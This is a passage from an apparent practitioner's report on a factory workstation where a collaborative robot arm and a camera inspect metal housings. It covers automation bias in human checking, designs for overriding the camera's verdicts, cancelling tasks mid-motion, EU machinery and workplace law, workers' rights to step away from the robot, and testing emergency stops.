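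Another option is to display a pair of eyes that look towards the arm's next target. Gualtieri and colleagues summarise an eye-tracking study which suggests that such eyes help people anticipate what the robot will do. The idea that they also prevent collisions is only an inference. Another study in the same collection found that people considered a robot more transparent when the researchers described it in human terms, especially after a failure that people could understand. Their general trust did not differ significantly. A name and a friendly description may make a robot seem more transparent without helping workers predict its next move, so asking them where the arm will go is a better test than asking whether they find the robot easy to understand.

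### People who inspect after a robot miss more

A worker who has the last look at every part may not check it properly. In *Lean back or lean in*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students search 320 images of circuit boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults. Each image was blurred except inside a small square that the student moved with the mouse, which let the researchers record how much of each board the students uncovered and how long they took.

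Twenty-two participants worked alone. The other 20 were to double-check the work of a robot arm, which they believed had already inspected the boards and marked the defects in red. In fact, the arm only pretended to inspect, and the researchers had prepared the marks. In the first three quarters of the session, the marks covered all 72 defects. In the last quarter, they covered 19 of 24, leaving five for the participants to find.

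People working alone found an average of 4.23 of these five defects, while those following the robot found 3.30, so the share missed was about 15% and 34% respectively. But the two groups spent similar amounts of time on each image, uncovered around 90% of each board, and gave similar ratings of their own effort and sense of responsibility. Cymek and colleagues suggest that people following the robot kept up the routine of searching but paid less attention to what they saw. They compare this with a study in which most airline pilots looked at the display showing the autopilot's mode but did not notice that the mode was wrong for the situation.

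The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks from the reported p-value of 0.029. The test statistic (Z = −1.83) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.07 in a two-sided test, so the researchers appear to have tested only for worse performance. That is defensible because they had predicted it, but the study should be repeated because the result is based on five defects per person.

Another possible explanation is that people following the robot tried just as hard but had less practice at finding defects and less reason to expect one. By the last quarter, they had seen 240 images without coming across a single unmarked defect, while people working alone had found dozens of defects themselves. Under either explanation, a factory worker who checks a good camera's results has very few defects left to find and is likely to get worse at finding them.

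The effect does not appear in every shared task. In an earlier experiment that Cymek and colleagues describe, people filled gift bags with cotton balls equally well alone and with a robot. The effect also occurs between people. When two people checked chemical products one after the other, the second checked less often after learning that the first rarely made mistakes. Under the rule that two people must agree before the bench passes a part that the camera has failed, the second person should therefore judge the part before hearing what the first one thinks.

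If the laboratory result also holds in factories, a log with 600 confirmations shows only that the worker pressed a button 600 times. Timing how long workers look at each part would not show whether they check it effectively either, because the less successful group in the experiment looked for just as long as the more successful one.

### Confirming, vetoing or sampling

A worker can have a say over the camera's results in three basic ways: by confirming each one, vetoing those that look wrong, or reviewing a sample. These options differ greatly in cost.

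Suppose the camera checks two parts, the housing and its cover, in each 90-second cycle. Over 300 cycles, or 450 minutes of work, it passes or fails 600 parts. Suppose also that six of the parts it passes are faulty. Participants in the study by Cymek and colleagues took about 19 seconds to inspect each image at first and 11 seconds with practice, which is a rough guide to inspection times here.

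Inspecting every part for 11 seconds before confirming takes the worker 110 minutes a shift, or nearly a quarter of the working time. At 19 seconds it would take 190 minutes. Unless the worker can inspect while waiting for the arm, 11 seconds per part lengthens each cycle from 90 to 112 seconds, and output drops from 300 housings to about 240. If the worker detected faults at the same rate as the people who followed the robot, they would still miss two of the six faulty parts.

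An employer will be tempted to plan two seconds per confirmation instead, which adds up to only 20 minutes. A worker can press a button in two seconds but can't search a casting for cracks in that time. More than any of the other designs, this one makes workers responsible for the camera's mistakes without giving them a realistic chance to catch those mistakes.

With a veto, the robot's verdict on a part stands unless the worker objects. If the worker has doubts about 12 parts a shift and spends 20 seconds on each, the checks take four minutes. A veto works for defects the worker comes across anyway, such as a crack beside a hole they are driving a screw into, but does little for a flaw on a face that nobody looks at during assembly. If the employer expects the worker to inspect every part before deciding whether to object, a veto takes as long as confirming every verdict.

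For a sample, the worker might inspect one part in 20 before seeing the camera's result. Thirty parts a shift, at an unhurried 19 seconds each, take nine and a half minutes. The sample is mainly a check on the camera, since it would catch a faulty part only about once every four shifts, even if the worker did as well as the people who worked alone. After 20 shifts the worker has inspected 600 parts, enough to estimate roughly how often the camera is wrong and to notice if it gets much worse.

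| Design | Time per shift | Faulty parts caught, out of six per shift | What the worker controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm after a full inspection | 110 minutes | About four | Every verdict |
| Confirm after a glance | 20 minutes | Unknown, probably few | Every verdict, but only on paper |
| Veto | About 4 minutes | Those that show up during assembly | Any verdict the worker has reason to doubt |
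| Review one part in 20 | About 10 minutes | About one every four shifts | Whether to go on trusting the camera, if the results can lead to switching it off |

These figures are illustrative, because nobody has shown that a metal housing takes as long to inspect as a picture of a circuit board. The comparison still suggests that a sensible approach for the bench is to combine a veto on every part, a blind sample of 30, and a full inspection of the 30 or so parts where the camera's result is least certain. At 11 seconds each, inspecting the uncertain parts adds five and a half minutes, for a total of 19. That is slightly less than the 20 minutes needed for 600 two-second confirmations, and the worker spends the time on parts where a second opinion can make a difference.

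Inspecting every part makes sense if a missed defect could injure someone later. The employer then has to allow time for it and should rotate workers through the job. If inspectors judged each part before seeing the camera's result, their work would also be closer to that of the participants who searched alone.

### Withdrawing permission in mid-task

Suppose the worker rejects a housing while the arm is already carrying it to the good stack. If the arm stops immediately, it may leave 3 kg of metal hanging above the worker's forearms, but if it finishes the movement, the reject ends up among the good parts.

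In computing, an operation is atomic if it either happens completely or not at all. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, points out that physical actions are not like this and that stopping halfway can create risks of its own. Gill-Lakhowal also separates withdrawn authority from a fault or a hazard. The arm can carry the cracked housing without endangering anyone, but it no longer has permission to put it on the good stack. The project team should therefore approve an exit for each phase of the task in advance. One possible plan for the bench looks like this:

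| When the worker withdraws permission | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| Before the arm grips the housing | It stays where it is. |
| While it carries the housing | It moves to the nearest position clear of the worker and stops. When the worker presses "continue", it puts the housing in a tray for disputed parts. |
| While it lowers the housing into the fixture | It lifts the housing out again, or sets it down and keeps hold if the locating pins have already engaged. |
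| After it has released the housing | The software marks the part as disputed and blocks its shipment. The arm brings it back on request. |

The exit plan needs its own "cancel" command, separate from the stop button. A person who presses the stop button may be in danger, and Annex III does not allow anything to prevent a machine from stopping once someone has given the command. If the button triggered the exit plan, the arm could move to a tray while someone's sleeve was caught in the arm.

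The team should also be wary of exits that let the robot finish an action after a worker cancels it. These are justified where stopping halfway would be more dangerous, such as when a housing is balanced on the edge of the fixture. If the integrator uses them only because they are easier to program, the robot does what the worker objected to before the cancellation takes effect.

Existing control standards may already provide some ways to interrupt a robot's task. Gill-Lakhowal mentions PackML, a set of standard machine states from the packaging industry, and ISA-88, a standard for controlling batch processes, but advises checking what they cover. A "hold" state might control what the arm does but leave the AI's wrong verdict on a housing in the production database, where it could later cause the housing to be released for shipment.

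A robot can also keep moving while a cancellation is on its way. If the signal takes 1.5 seconds to travel from the screen through a server and the task software to an arm moving at 500 mm per second, the arm covers another 75 cm. Gill-Lakhowal recommends documenting how quickly a withdrawal reaches the actuator, who approved the exit, and what authority the robot had throughout the action. The team can test the plan by withdrawing permission at random points and comparing the robot's behaviour with what the team approved.

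If a robot plans its own movements, a worker's cancellation has to apply to the goal as well as the path. Otherwise, planning software that treats the cancelled movement as an obstacle may find another route to the same goal, and the worker would have to cancel again and again. One cancellation should hold until a person gives new permission.

### Robots that go on learning

The Machinery Regulation has further rules for control systems with self-evolving behaviour. They would matter if, for example, the integrator replaced the taught gripping positions with software that improves its grip from experience. The dispute over whether a frozen model counts as self-evolving also affects these rules, but they are worth applying to any learned system that moves the arm.

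A control system that uses AI must not make the robot act beyond its defined task and movement space. For example, a gripping program might start swinging a housing across the worker's side of the bench because that saves half a second. The simplest protection is a conventional safety controller that stops the arm at a fixed boundary, regardless of the AI software's commands. The limit on the task is less familiar. If the manufacturer has defined the task as lifting and holding, the arm may not start fitting seals because the worker is slow at it. Legislators wrote this rule for safety, but it also prevents the software from gradually taking over the worker's part of the job.

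The manufacturer's risk assessment has to cover hazards from intended changes in the machine's behaviour, as far as these hazards are foreseeable when the machine reaches the market. A project team can ask to see which changes the manufacturer considered. If the manufacturer considered none, the learning function should stay off.

When software performs a safety function in such a machine, the control system must record data on the software's safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for one year. A separate log of interventions and safety software versions covers five years. The forklift without records in Ståhl and Romani's example would probably breach the one-year rule if its braking system counts as self-evolving.

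These records exist only to show a national authority, at its reasoned request, that the machine complies. The Regulation does not entitle an injured worker to see them, and they do not cover quality verdicts. The bench therefore needs its own record of the image, the verdict and the worker's objection, in case the worker and the supervisor disagree about whether the camera passed a visibly cracked housing. The employer should agree with the workers' representatives that nobody will use this record to rate individuals.

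Annex III also requires that it be possible "at all times" to correct the machine in order to maintain its inherent safety, but it does not specify who makes the correction or how quickly. Stopping the arm is not enough, because it may repeat the same fault after the restart. A technician on any shift should therefore be able to restore an earlier, validated version of the gripping software kept at the bench. If only the supplier can do this, and its office is closed for the weekend, the manufacturer will find it hard to argue that correction is possible at all times.

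Some proposed systems would adapt to the worker as well as to the parts. Gualtieri and colleagues describe an architecture that adjusts the robot's speed and distance to suit the worker's preferences and level of trust in the robot. Within validated limits, this could make the work more comfortable. But if the robot comes closer because the system has inferred that the worker trusts it, the worker has had no say in that decision. The screen should show the adjustment and let the worker undo it.

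### When the arm rides on a mobile base

If an integrator mounts the arm on a self-driving base to serve several benches, Annex III adds rules for autonomous mobile machinery. Such machinery performs its essential safety functions without an operator's constant involvement. It must work inside an enclosed, protected zone or detect people and obstacles nearby, or do both if the risk assessment requires it.

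Where relevant, the machine must also have a supervisory function, a device that lets a remote supervisor receive information and alerts from it. The supervisor can order the machine only to stop, start, or move to a safe position and a safe state. These orders work only while the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are operational. The machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive. Its control system must perform the safety functions by itself, even while following a remote order.

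The supervisor's powers are deliberately narrow. They do not include changing a quality verdict or sending the robot to a different job, so the supervisor cannot use them to manage the benches from a control room. Remote starting could still undo a worker's stop. For example, the supervisor might see an idle machine with nobody in its way and start it while the worker is examining a housing. The integrator can prevent this by ensuring that a stop triggered at the machine can be released only there.

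The general rules on stop controls do not apply to the travelling function, which has its own braking and stopping requirements. The specification should therefore state that the stop button on the arm also stops the base.

### Oversight standards and robots driven by large models

Technical standards are supposed to turn abilities such as those in Article 14 into requirements that engineers can measure. JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, is responsible for developing these standards for the AI Act. Its draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-1, also covers logging and transparency.

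*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gives the delay in standards as one reason for postponing the rules on high-risk AI. When the Commission listed the first AI Act standard, on quality management, there was still no listed standard that a supplier could use to show that people can overrule its system. EUROGIP noted in August that there were no harmonised standards on AI under the Machinery Regulation either.

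Even a finished oversight standard may leave many details of a particular workstation undecided. JTC 21 writes standards for AI systems in general, including those that sort job applications, so its requirements are unlikely to specify how many housings a tray should hold or how many seconds a worker needs. Buyers will have to put such figures in the purchase contract.

The gap is wider for robots whose movements come from large learned models. In 2025, Google DeepMind and other developers presented models that turn camera images and an instruction in ordinary language directly into movements. Hsu (2026), in *Physical AI commercialization's safety gap*, argues that existing safety frameworks pose a fundamental problem for the race to commercialise such machines, because they assume deterministic robots (ones that respond to the same input in the same way) in controlled environments, whereas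 the new machines make decisions in changing surroundings. The criticism is only partly true of European machinery law, which has rules on self-evolving behaviour. But those rules set outer limits on a robot's task and movement space, and a robot can stay within them and still do something that nobody at the bench expected.

A model of this kind would make some overrides easier for workers, who could tell the arm to leave a housing alone instead of searching a menu. But the arm could misinterpret "not that one" in a noisy hall or apply it to the wrong housing. Workers should therefore still have physical "reject" and "cancel" buttons alongside spoken instructions. The robot should also show which housing it has identified from the instruction before it touches anything.

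## Giving workers a way to step back, refuse or object

The controls described so far change what the robot does while the worker stays beside it, but after the incident with the cracked housing, the worker wanted to assemble by hand for the rest of the shift. European law gives workers a firm right to walk away from a dangerous robot, but no general right to decline to work with a safe one. Their options for declining a safe robot are limited and depend on their health, the data the employer collects, or what their representatives have negotiated.

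### Leaving a dangerous bench

Workers' right to leave a dangerous workstation comes from the European Union's *Council Directive of 12 June 1989* (1989), the Framework Directive on workplace safety. A worker who leaves because of "serious, imminent and unavoidable danger" may not suffer any disadvantage for it. While serious and imminent danger lasts, the employer may not ask workers to resume, except in exceptional cases and for good reasons. This restriction also protects the colleague whom a supervisor might otherwise send to keep the line running.

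If the arm at the example bench keeps moving after someone presses the emergency stop, the worker can clearly leave. Other cases are harder because the danger must be "unavoidable". If the stop button works, an employer could argue that pressing it would have removed the danger, so the worker had no reason to leave.

The European Union's Framework Directive also requires that workers who face serious and imminent danger and cannot reach their immediate superior be able to take appropriate steps themselves, using the knowledge and technical means they have. They must not be disadvantaged for doing so unless they were careless or negligent. Pressing the emergency stop is such a step, so the directive gives some of the protection against complaints about lost output that the Machinery Regulation lacks. A worker who stops the robot arm merely because it is behaving oddly has a weaker claim to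 this protection.

National law sets the details and can give workers more protection. The French Labour Code protects workers who had reasonable grounds to believe that the danger was serious and imminent, and it bars the employer from docking their pay. This test is better for work with robots because a worker who sees the arm jerk cannot tell whether the software has chosen a new path or a safety function is failing, and should be protected even if the belief turns out to be wrong. An employer in any member state can adopt this test in its own rules.

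None of this covers slow harm, such as a wrist that hurts a little more each month. Workers and their representatives can appeal to the safety authority if they think the employer's measures are inadequate, but the worker normally keeps working in the meantime.

### No general right to decline a safe cobot

No EU rule gives workers a general right to refuse to work with a safe cobot. If the workstation is safe and lawful, refusing to use it usually means refusing an ordinary instruction, and national employment law determines whether the employer can respond with a warning or dismissal.

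The provisions that come closest to a right to refuse to work with a collaborative robot do not establish one. The AI Act gives the power to decide not to use a high-risk system to whoever the employer assigns to oversee it. The opt-out mechanisms in the European Parliament's 2017 resolution are switches on the robot, and the social partners' 2020 agreement lets workers contest only personnel decisions. Article 31 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees working conditions that respect health, safety and dignity, but it is too general to determine who works at which workstation.

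A decent argument for a broader right is that a worker may reasonably not want to spend years beside a machine that feels threatening, even if the force measurements are fine. In the experiment by Gervasi and colleagues, people who could not control the timing of the arm felt less safe, and practice did not significantly change that.

The robot may be the healthier option. EU-OSHA's 2023 policy brief *Automating physical tasks using AI-based systems in the workplace* describes a cobot at a Slovenian plant that lifts parts of 2.5 to 3.5 kg some 600 to 700 times a day. Workers previously lifted that daily total of 1.5 to 2.5 tonnes themselves. An unconditional right to go back to the old method could put that weight back on the worker who opts out, or on a colleague. The manual alternative therefore needs a hoist or a lower target, and the weight is a poor reason to offer no alternative if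 the employer provides neither.

### Adapting the work to the person

The European Union's Framework Directive requires employers to adapt the work to the individual, especially when they design workplaces and choose equipment and working methods, partly to alleviate monotonous work and "work at a predetermined work-rate". The Machinery Regulation contains a similar principle for manufacturers, but the directive binds employers, so an employer cannot answer a complaint about a 90-second timer by blaming the integrator. When giving someone a task, the employer must also consider that person's capabilities as regards health and safety.

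These are principles, so they rarely entitle a worker to a particular solution. Workers can use them to request a slower arm, a different holding height or shorter periods at the bench, and an employer who has never considered such a request is in breach.

Workers with a medical reason have more legal protection. Any worker who wants regular health surveillance appropriate to the risks of the job must be able to get it, and employers must protect particularly sensitive groups against the dangers that specifically affect them. Under Directive 92/85/EEC, if the risk assessment finds a risk to a pregnant worker, for instance because the robot arm moves at the height of the worker's abdomen, the employer must first adjust the working conditions or hours. If that is not feasible, the employer must move the worker to another job, and if that is not feasible either, grant leave. The worker keeps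 their employment rights throughout, including pay or an adequate allowance. This is the closest EU law comes to a step-back procedure, and it works as a template because it sets out the order of the steps and the pay arrangements in advance.

Disability is the other strong ground. Directive 2000/78/EC on equal treatment in employment requires employers to make reasonable accommodation, the changes a particular disabled person needs in order to work, unless the burden on the employer would be disproportionate. *HR Rail* (2022) concerned a trainee track worker who needed a pacemaker and could no longer go near the railway's electromagnetic fields. The EU's Court of Justice held that accommodation can include moving the worker to another job they can do, if a post is vacant and the burden is not disproportionate.

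A cobot worker with a pacemaker could make much the same argument if the pacemaker's manufacturer advised against working close to the arm's motors. So could someone with an anxiety disorder that sudden movements make worse, if the disorder is long-term and hinders them at work. Simply disliking the robot does not count as a disability. The duty can also require an employer to provide a cobot, since a worker with a damaged back may need the arm that a colleague wants to avoid. The employer therefore has to assess each case individually, and requiring everyone to use the cobot would be as risky as letting anyone opt out.

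### Objecting to the data and not the arm

Some workers accept the robot arm but object to what the bench records about them, such as who rejected which part and how long each step took. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives them a right to a copy of their personal data. If the employer justifies the recording by its "legitimate interests", workers can also object for reasons specific to their situation. The employer must then stop processing the data unless it can show compelling reasons that override the worker's interests, or needs the data for legal claims.

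Workers have no right to object if the employer relies on a different justification, such as a legal duty to keep the records. Consent is a poor justification at work because workers depend on their employer and can seldom refuse freely. An "I agree" button shown at login on the bench therefore gives them little chance to opt out.

Pape (2026), in *Towards a quality jobs act*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, notes that the GDPR is open to interpretation on whether and when employers can use some forms of monitoring. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, add that a system can meet data protection rules and still impose unreasonable targets or unfair schedules. At the bench, a successful objection might remove the worker's name from the log, but the worker would still have to fit the seal on the next housing when it arrived.

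### Before the manual bench goes

A worker's room to step back from a robot depends on decisions that managers make months earlier. The European Union's Framework Directive requires employers to consult workers or their representatives about the safety and health consequences of new technology when planning and introducing it. Safety representatives must take part in a balanced way, or be consulted "in advance and in good time", on any measure that may substantially affect safety and health. The employer does not need their agreement.

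The three companies in EU-OSHA's brief involved workers at different stages. At the Slovenian plant, management and the technology department decided to introduce the cobot, tested it and obtained the safety approvals. The operators got to know the machine and received training only after that.

At an automotive supplier's factory in Portugal, developers and engineers chose the tasks and the technology before workers became involved. The cobot sews bags, and workers supply the material and check the seams. Some were reluctant to use it because they felt unsafe. For one week they could choose between the cobot and a manual machine, and then the company removed the manual machine.

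The company reported that the workers' concerns went away as they gained experience. That may be true, and the change did benefit them, because they now rotate every two hours instead of spending eight at one station. But once the manual machine had gone, a worker who was still afraid had little to gain by saying so. A week is also too short to tell whether people dislike the robot or are just not used to it. Keeping the manual machine for three months would have taken up some floor space, but it would have given the company a better answer.

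The third company, founded in Germany, uses cobots that hold workpieces during assembly, much like the one at the example bench. A worker there can ask for a robot, and a specialist assesses whether the idea is feasible. If so, the company forms a project team that includes the works council and data protection officers. When the idea comes from elsewhere, workers typically join after the concept phase, but they can keep suggesting changes once the robot is running. The company considers early involvement the strongest influence on trust.

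EU-OSHA presents all three cases as successful introductions, and the accounts come largely from the companies. They do not include how many workers wanted to avoid the cobot, but they show that a company can let workers ask for a robot and assess the request as part of its normal planning. Workers could use the same channel to ask to do without one.

### What works councils and unions can secure

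In Germany, employees in establishments with at least five permanent staff can elect a works council. Under the Works Constitution Act, the employer must inform the council in good time about planned technical installations and working procedures, including the use of AI, and discuss their effects on employees. If the council has to assess an AI system, the law treats an outside expert's help as necessary, so the employer pays for it.

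On some subjects, including introducing technical devices that monitor employees' behaviour or performance, the employer cannot act without the council's agreement. The courts apply this rule to any device capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. The employer therefore needs the council's consent for a bench that logs each worker's rejections and cycle times, but probably not for a robot arm that records nothing about individuals. If the two sides fail to agree, a conciliation board with an impartial chair decides.

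This gives the council leverage on matters outside its veto. It can offer to accept the log if the employer keeps a manual bench and lets people use it, which the conciliation board could not normally impose in a dispute over monitoring. Health protection is also subject to co-determination, so where the risk assessment has identified a hazard at the robot, the council can press for an alternative bench as a protective measure. German employees can also take a personal grievance to the works council, which must pursue it with the employer if it finds the complaint justified.

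Swedish law puts less weight on consent and more on the power to stop work. An employer bound by a collective agreement must negotiate with the union before deciding on an important change, which usually includes a new cobot line. If the talks fail, the employer decides. Safety representatives can halt work that poses an immediate and serious danger to life or health if the employer does not remedy it at once, and the work stays suspended until the Work Environment Authority has taken a position. A frightened worker can therefore rely on the representative to confront the employer. The German rules are more useful when a workstation is safe but unpleasant.

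Agreements can also create rights that the law does not. The 2021 national collective agreement for Spanish banks gave employees the right not to be subject to decisions based exclusively on automated variables, except where the law provides for them. An employee who disagreed with a decision based only on an algorithm could ask for people designated by the bank to intervene. The agreement was written for offices and personnel decisions, but a factory agreement could similarly require a named person to review a task assignment or a decision based on camera images when a worker objects.

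Some evidence suggests that consulting workers need not reduce output. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, in which consultation preserved the productivity gains from new technology while improving job quality. Three firms is a small sample, and consultation is easier in a country where firms are used to it. Where workers have no representatives, nobody is likely to negotiate a manual bench for them.

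### EU plans for algorithmic management in December 2026

New EU legislation could give workers stronger rights over the task software, though probably not over the robot arm. The task software is a form of algorithmic management, which means using software to do supervisors' work, such as allocating tasks, setting shifts or rating performance. The Platform Work Directive already requires human oversight and review of automated decisions, but only for people who work through digital platforms. The AI Act covers only software that meets its definition of AI. At the example bench, a simple program with hand-written rules could give the fiddly jobs to the fastest worker and fall outside both laws.

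The European Parliament's employment committee called for a law on algorithmic management in November 2025 (European Parliament, *MEPs call for new rules on the use of algorithmic management*). The full Parliament adopted a resolution on 17 December by 451 votes to 45, with 153 abstentions (European Parliament, summary of *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace*, 2025).

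Accounts differ on what Parliament asked for. Pape says it called for a directive, whereas Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU lawmakers send mixed messages on new rules for AI*, reported that lawmakers had removed the call for a legislative initiative after opposition led by the centre-right. Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work* reconciles the two accounts by reporting that Parliament wanted EU action but did not specify its legal form. The Commission's reply in March 2026 was just as vague.

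The Commission has since moved towards legislation through its planned Quality Jobs Act. It consulted unions and employers a second time from 20 July to 28 September 2026 on five subjects, including algorithmic management, according to the European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026). As of 9 December, the Commission had not published the proposal but planned to present it on 15 December.

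*Draft EU law would ban AI brain monitoring at work* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a leaked draft would ban using AI to assess workers' cognitive abilities or states from brain data, with possible exceptions, such as tracking fatigue in high-risk settings. Member states would also have to keep employers' use of algorithmic management proportionate. *'You're fired!' EU moves to ban algorithmic sacking* (Euronews, 2026) reports that one leaked draft would forbid dismissal by algorithm and let unions request reviews of flawed systems, with compensation for harm. A union could perhaps use such a review to challenge software that always gives the same person the worst jobs. Neither report mentions a right to decline work with a robot, and the text can still change before the Commission adopts it and again in negotiations between Parliament and governments.

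The unions want binding rules. ETUC (2026) demanded legislation on algorithmic management in its reply to the first consultation, and industriAll Europe reported that in July ETUC called the Commission's ideas not ambitious enough. Finunions' *Algorithmic management is already part of everyday working life* (2026) asks that workers have a say before new technology arrives. The unions were not satisfied with the leaks and asked the Commission to rework the act, according to Teraz.sk's *Odborári žiadajú EK prepracovať zákon o kvalitných pracovných miestach* (2026).

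Employers consider the existing law sufficient. DigitalEurope's *Joint statement on the European Parliament's INL on AI at work* (2025) calls it "world-leading" and comprehensive, and BusinessEurope (2026) also points to the AI Act, the GDPR and existing labour law. The German employers' federation BDA (2026) warns that new rules would fragment regulation further. In *Competitiveness and quality jobs go hand in hand?*, Lilliehöök asks for simpler rules and respect for national labour models on behalf of Swedish employers.

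The complaint about fragmentation is fair, because many instruments already apply to one small bench. They still leave gaps, despite the claim that they are comprehensive. They don't cover the hand-written scheduling program or any decision about a worker that is partly automated or not serious enough for the GDPR. Aloisi and De Stefano propose closing such gaps with independent human review, a duty to suspend harmful systems and risk assessments that cover autonomy. These measures would be a real improvement for a worker who objects to the task software, but one who simply doesn't want to stand next to the arm would still need an agreement with the employer.

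### A step-back procedure for the example bench

Such an agreement can fit on one page. It should distinguish between reasons for stepping back, because a worker who sees a danger must be able to act at once, while one who is uneasy can usually finish the housing first. The draft below is written for a plant with six cobot benches, one manual bench with a hoist, and a works council or safety delegate.

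| Reason | Whom the worker tells | What happens straight away | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worker reasonably believes that the bench is dangerous | The supervisor or safety delegate, afterwards if necessary | The worker stops the arm and leaves, and nobody else works there | A competent person checks the bench and shows the worker the written result |
| Illness, pregnancy or disability | The occupational physician | The employer adjusts the bench or moves the worker | The physician and the worker agree on a date to review the arrangement |
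| Unease or lost trust | The team leader or safety delegate, without having to prove a fault | The worker moves to the manual bench for up to three shifts | The worker, team leader and safety delegate meet within five working days |
| Objection to one function, such as the camera | The team leader or works council | The worker keeps using the arm with the function switched off | Management and the works council decide within two weeks |

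The physician should tell the employer only what the worker can and cannot do, not the diagnosis. On a night shift with no team leader, a note in the shift log has to be enough. EU-OSHA found that companies benefit from both personal and anonymous feedback channels. Employers can't use anonymous feedback to move a particular worker to another bench, but they can learn from it that several people are afraid of the same robot movement.

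If two people want the manual bench at once, the second can inspect disputed parts or pack finished ones. When no suitable work is free, the employer may postpone a request based on unease, but must give the reason in writing and offer the next free place. It may not postpone the first two kinds of request.

Employers need an exact rule for paying workers who step back from a cobot. Suppose workers earn a bonus of 10 cents per housing and finish 300 a shift with the cobot but 220 by hand. Stepping back would then cost them €8 a shift, enough to keep some people at a bench they distrust. The employer should pay the worker's average bonus from the previous three months for as long as the arrangement lasts. When the arrangement protects safety, workers also have a legal argument, because under the European Union's Framework Directive safety measures must not cost workers money.

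At the meeting, the participants look for a cause they can remove. The worker from the cracked-housing incident might return once the screen has a "reject" button. If there is nothing to fix and the worker still doesn't want to go back, a permanent swap with a colleague who likes the cobot places little burden on the employer. Where no swap is possible, the employer can insist on a return. The agreement should state this openly and let the worker take the decision to the works council or a joint committee before returning.

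### How such a procedure fails

The easiest way to defeat the procedure is to scrap the manual bench, because workers then keep the right to step back but have nowhere to do the job by hand. This happened at the example factory in the spring, when the plant needed the floor space. The agreement should therefore forbid the employer to remove the last manual bench without the works council's consent. It should also require the plant to run the bench regularly, because after a year of disuse the hoist may no longer work and workers may have forgotten the assembly order.

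Production targets can also deter workers from using this right, though less visibly. If the target stays at 300 housings per bench while one person is working by hand, colleagues have to make up the shortfall of 80, and they will complain to that person. The supervisor has to lower the line's target for that shift so that workers who worry about being unpopular can use the right too.

A record of who stepped back helps with planning cover, but managers could also use it against workers in appraisals. Someone who used the manual bench twice in March may be described as having "limited flexibility" in their November appraisal. The agreement can allow only the people who arrange cover to see names, and require that the names be deleted after the review meeting. With only six benches, even a monthly count can identify people, so management should get totals for a longer period.

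Temporary workers are in the weakest position because an employer can respond to an agency worker who steps back by no longer asking for that person. A rule against disadvantaging workers is hard to enforce when the disadvantage is not being asked back. Letting the safety delegate make the request without naming the worker helps when a fault affects everyone, but not when one worker wants to change benches, because the request itself reveals who that worker is.

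Factories can also use the procedure as a substitute for fixing the robot. If the arm frightens people because it swings too close to their faces, moving each of them to the manual bench for three shifts doesn't change the swing. The integrator should have to check the program after two requests about the same movement within a month. Older or less confident workers can also end up at the manual bench permanently and miss the training for the next robot. Anyone who steps back should keep their place in that training.

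## Testing that the stop functions work

When a worker leaves the example bench because it seems dangerous, a competent person is supposed to check it and give the worker a written result. That person needs earlier figures for comparison, such as how quickly the arm stopped when it was new and how hard it would have pressed on a trapped hand. The integrator should measure these at commissioning, before anyone works at the bench, and the employer should repeat the tests for as long as the bench is in use.

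### Testing the whole bench

Certificates for the arm, the scanner and the safety controller do not show that the bench stops when it should. For example, a working scanner may be monitoring the wrong patch of floor. CEN's *Guidelines for the development and use of safety testing procedures* (CWA 17835, 2022) therefore describes how to test a complete application under real conditions of use. It is a workshop agreement, meaning that a group of interested organisations wrote it outside the normal standards process. It contains no safety requirements, and following it gives no presumption of conformity.

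CEN organises the tests by "skills", meaning what the application must be able to do to reduce a risk. Three of the six skills are relevant at the bench: limiting the energy of a contact, keeping a safe distance and limiting the range of movement. The other three concern robots that could fall over or are strapped to a person. The skills do not depend on the technology used, so the same distance test applies if the integrator replaces the scanner with a camera.

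Testers have to set the pass criteria before testing, based on the risk assessment. Otherwise someone who measures a stopping distance of 22 cm will be tempted to count it as a pass.

The agreement came out of COVR, an EU-funded project on robot safety that ran until December 2021. *Lifting barriers to collaborative robot safety deployment*, an article on CORDIS, the EU's research portal, describes the project's online toolkit, its plan for five test centres and its funding for companies. The most useful parts of the toolkit for a small integrator are the test protocols, which give step-by-step instructions and blank report forms.

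CEN's agreement covers only mechanical hazards and leaves out performance levels. A bench could pass every test today with a safety circuit that is likely to fail next year, so the integrator still has to calculate the circuit's reliability.

The integrator carries out the commissioning tests, and the employer's competent person inspects the installed bench before first use. The programmer should not be the only tester, because programmers tend to try the stops in situations they have already thought of. Factories rarely own the instruments for measuring contact forces, but they can hire a test laboratory. The Danish Technological Institute, for example, offers on-site measurements (*Pressure and force measurement of machines, robots, and mobile robots*).

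### Every stop, in every mode and position

The example bench has nine ways to trigger a stop: the knee bar, three emergency stop buttons, the button on the teach pendant, the "wait" button, the normal stop, the scanner and the arm's contact detection. The tester should try each one in production mode and in teaching mode, while the arm is reaching for a housing, carrying it and lowering it into the fixture. That makes at most 54 stops, which take less than two hours at two minutes each.

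The tester should try every emergency stop, because a wiring mistake may affect only one button. The first round should be slow, with an empty gripper, and the second at production speed, with the gripper carrying a housing. Everyone should stay out of reach during both rounds. A stop passes if the arm halts, the gripper holds, the clamp and conveyor stop where they should, and nothing moves again until someone gives the right command. For the "wait" button and the scanner, the tester also pushes against the stationary arm to check that it stays in place.

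In teaching mode, the tester measures the arm's speed, which should not exceed 250 mm per second. The tester also checks the enabling device by letting go of it and by squeezing it hard. The arm has to stop both times and stay still as the device returns through its middle position.

### Measuring stopping time and distance

A robot arm's stopping time is the sum of its reaction time, when the arm continues at full speed while the sensor and controller process the signal, and its braking time, when the arm slows to a standstill. COVR's *Maintain safe distance* (2021) is a protocol for measuring the stopping time and braking distance of a robot arm along one line.

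The tester should measure with the heaviest load, the highest speed and the longest reach that the program allows. At the bench, this means the robot carries a 3 kg housing at 1.0 m/s with its arm stretched out. The tester should repeat the measurement several times and use the worst result. They should measure at the outer edge of the housing, because that part would hit someone first.

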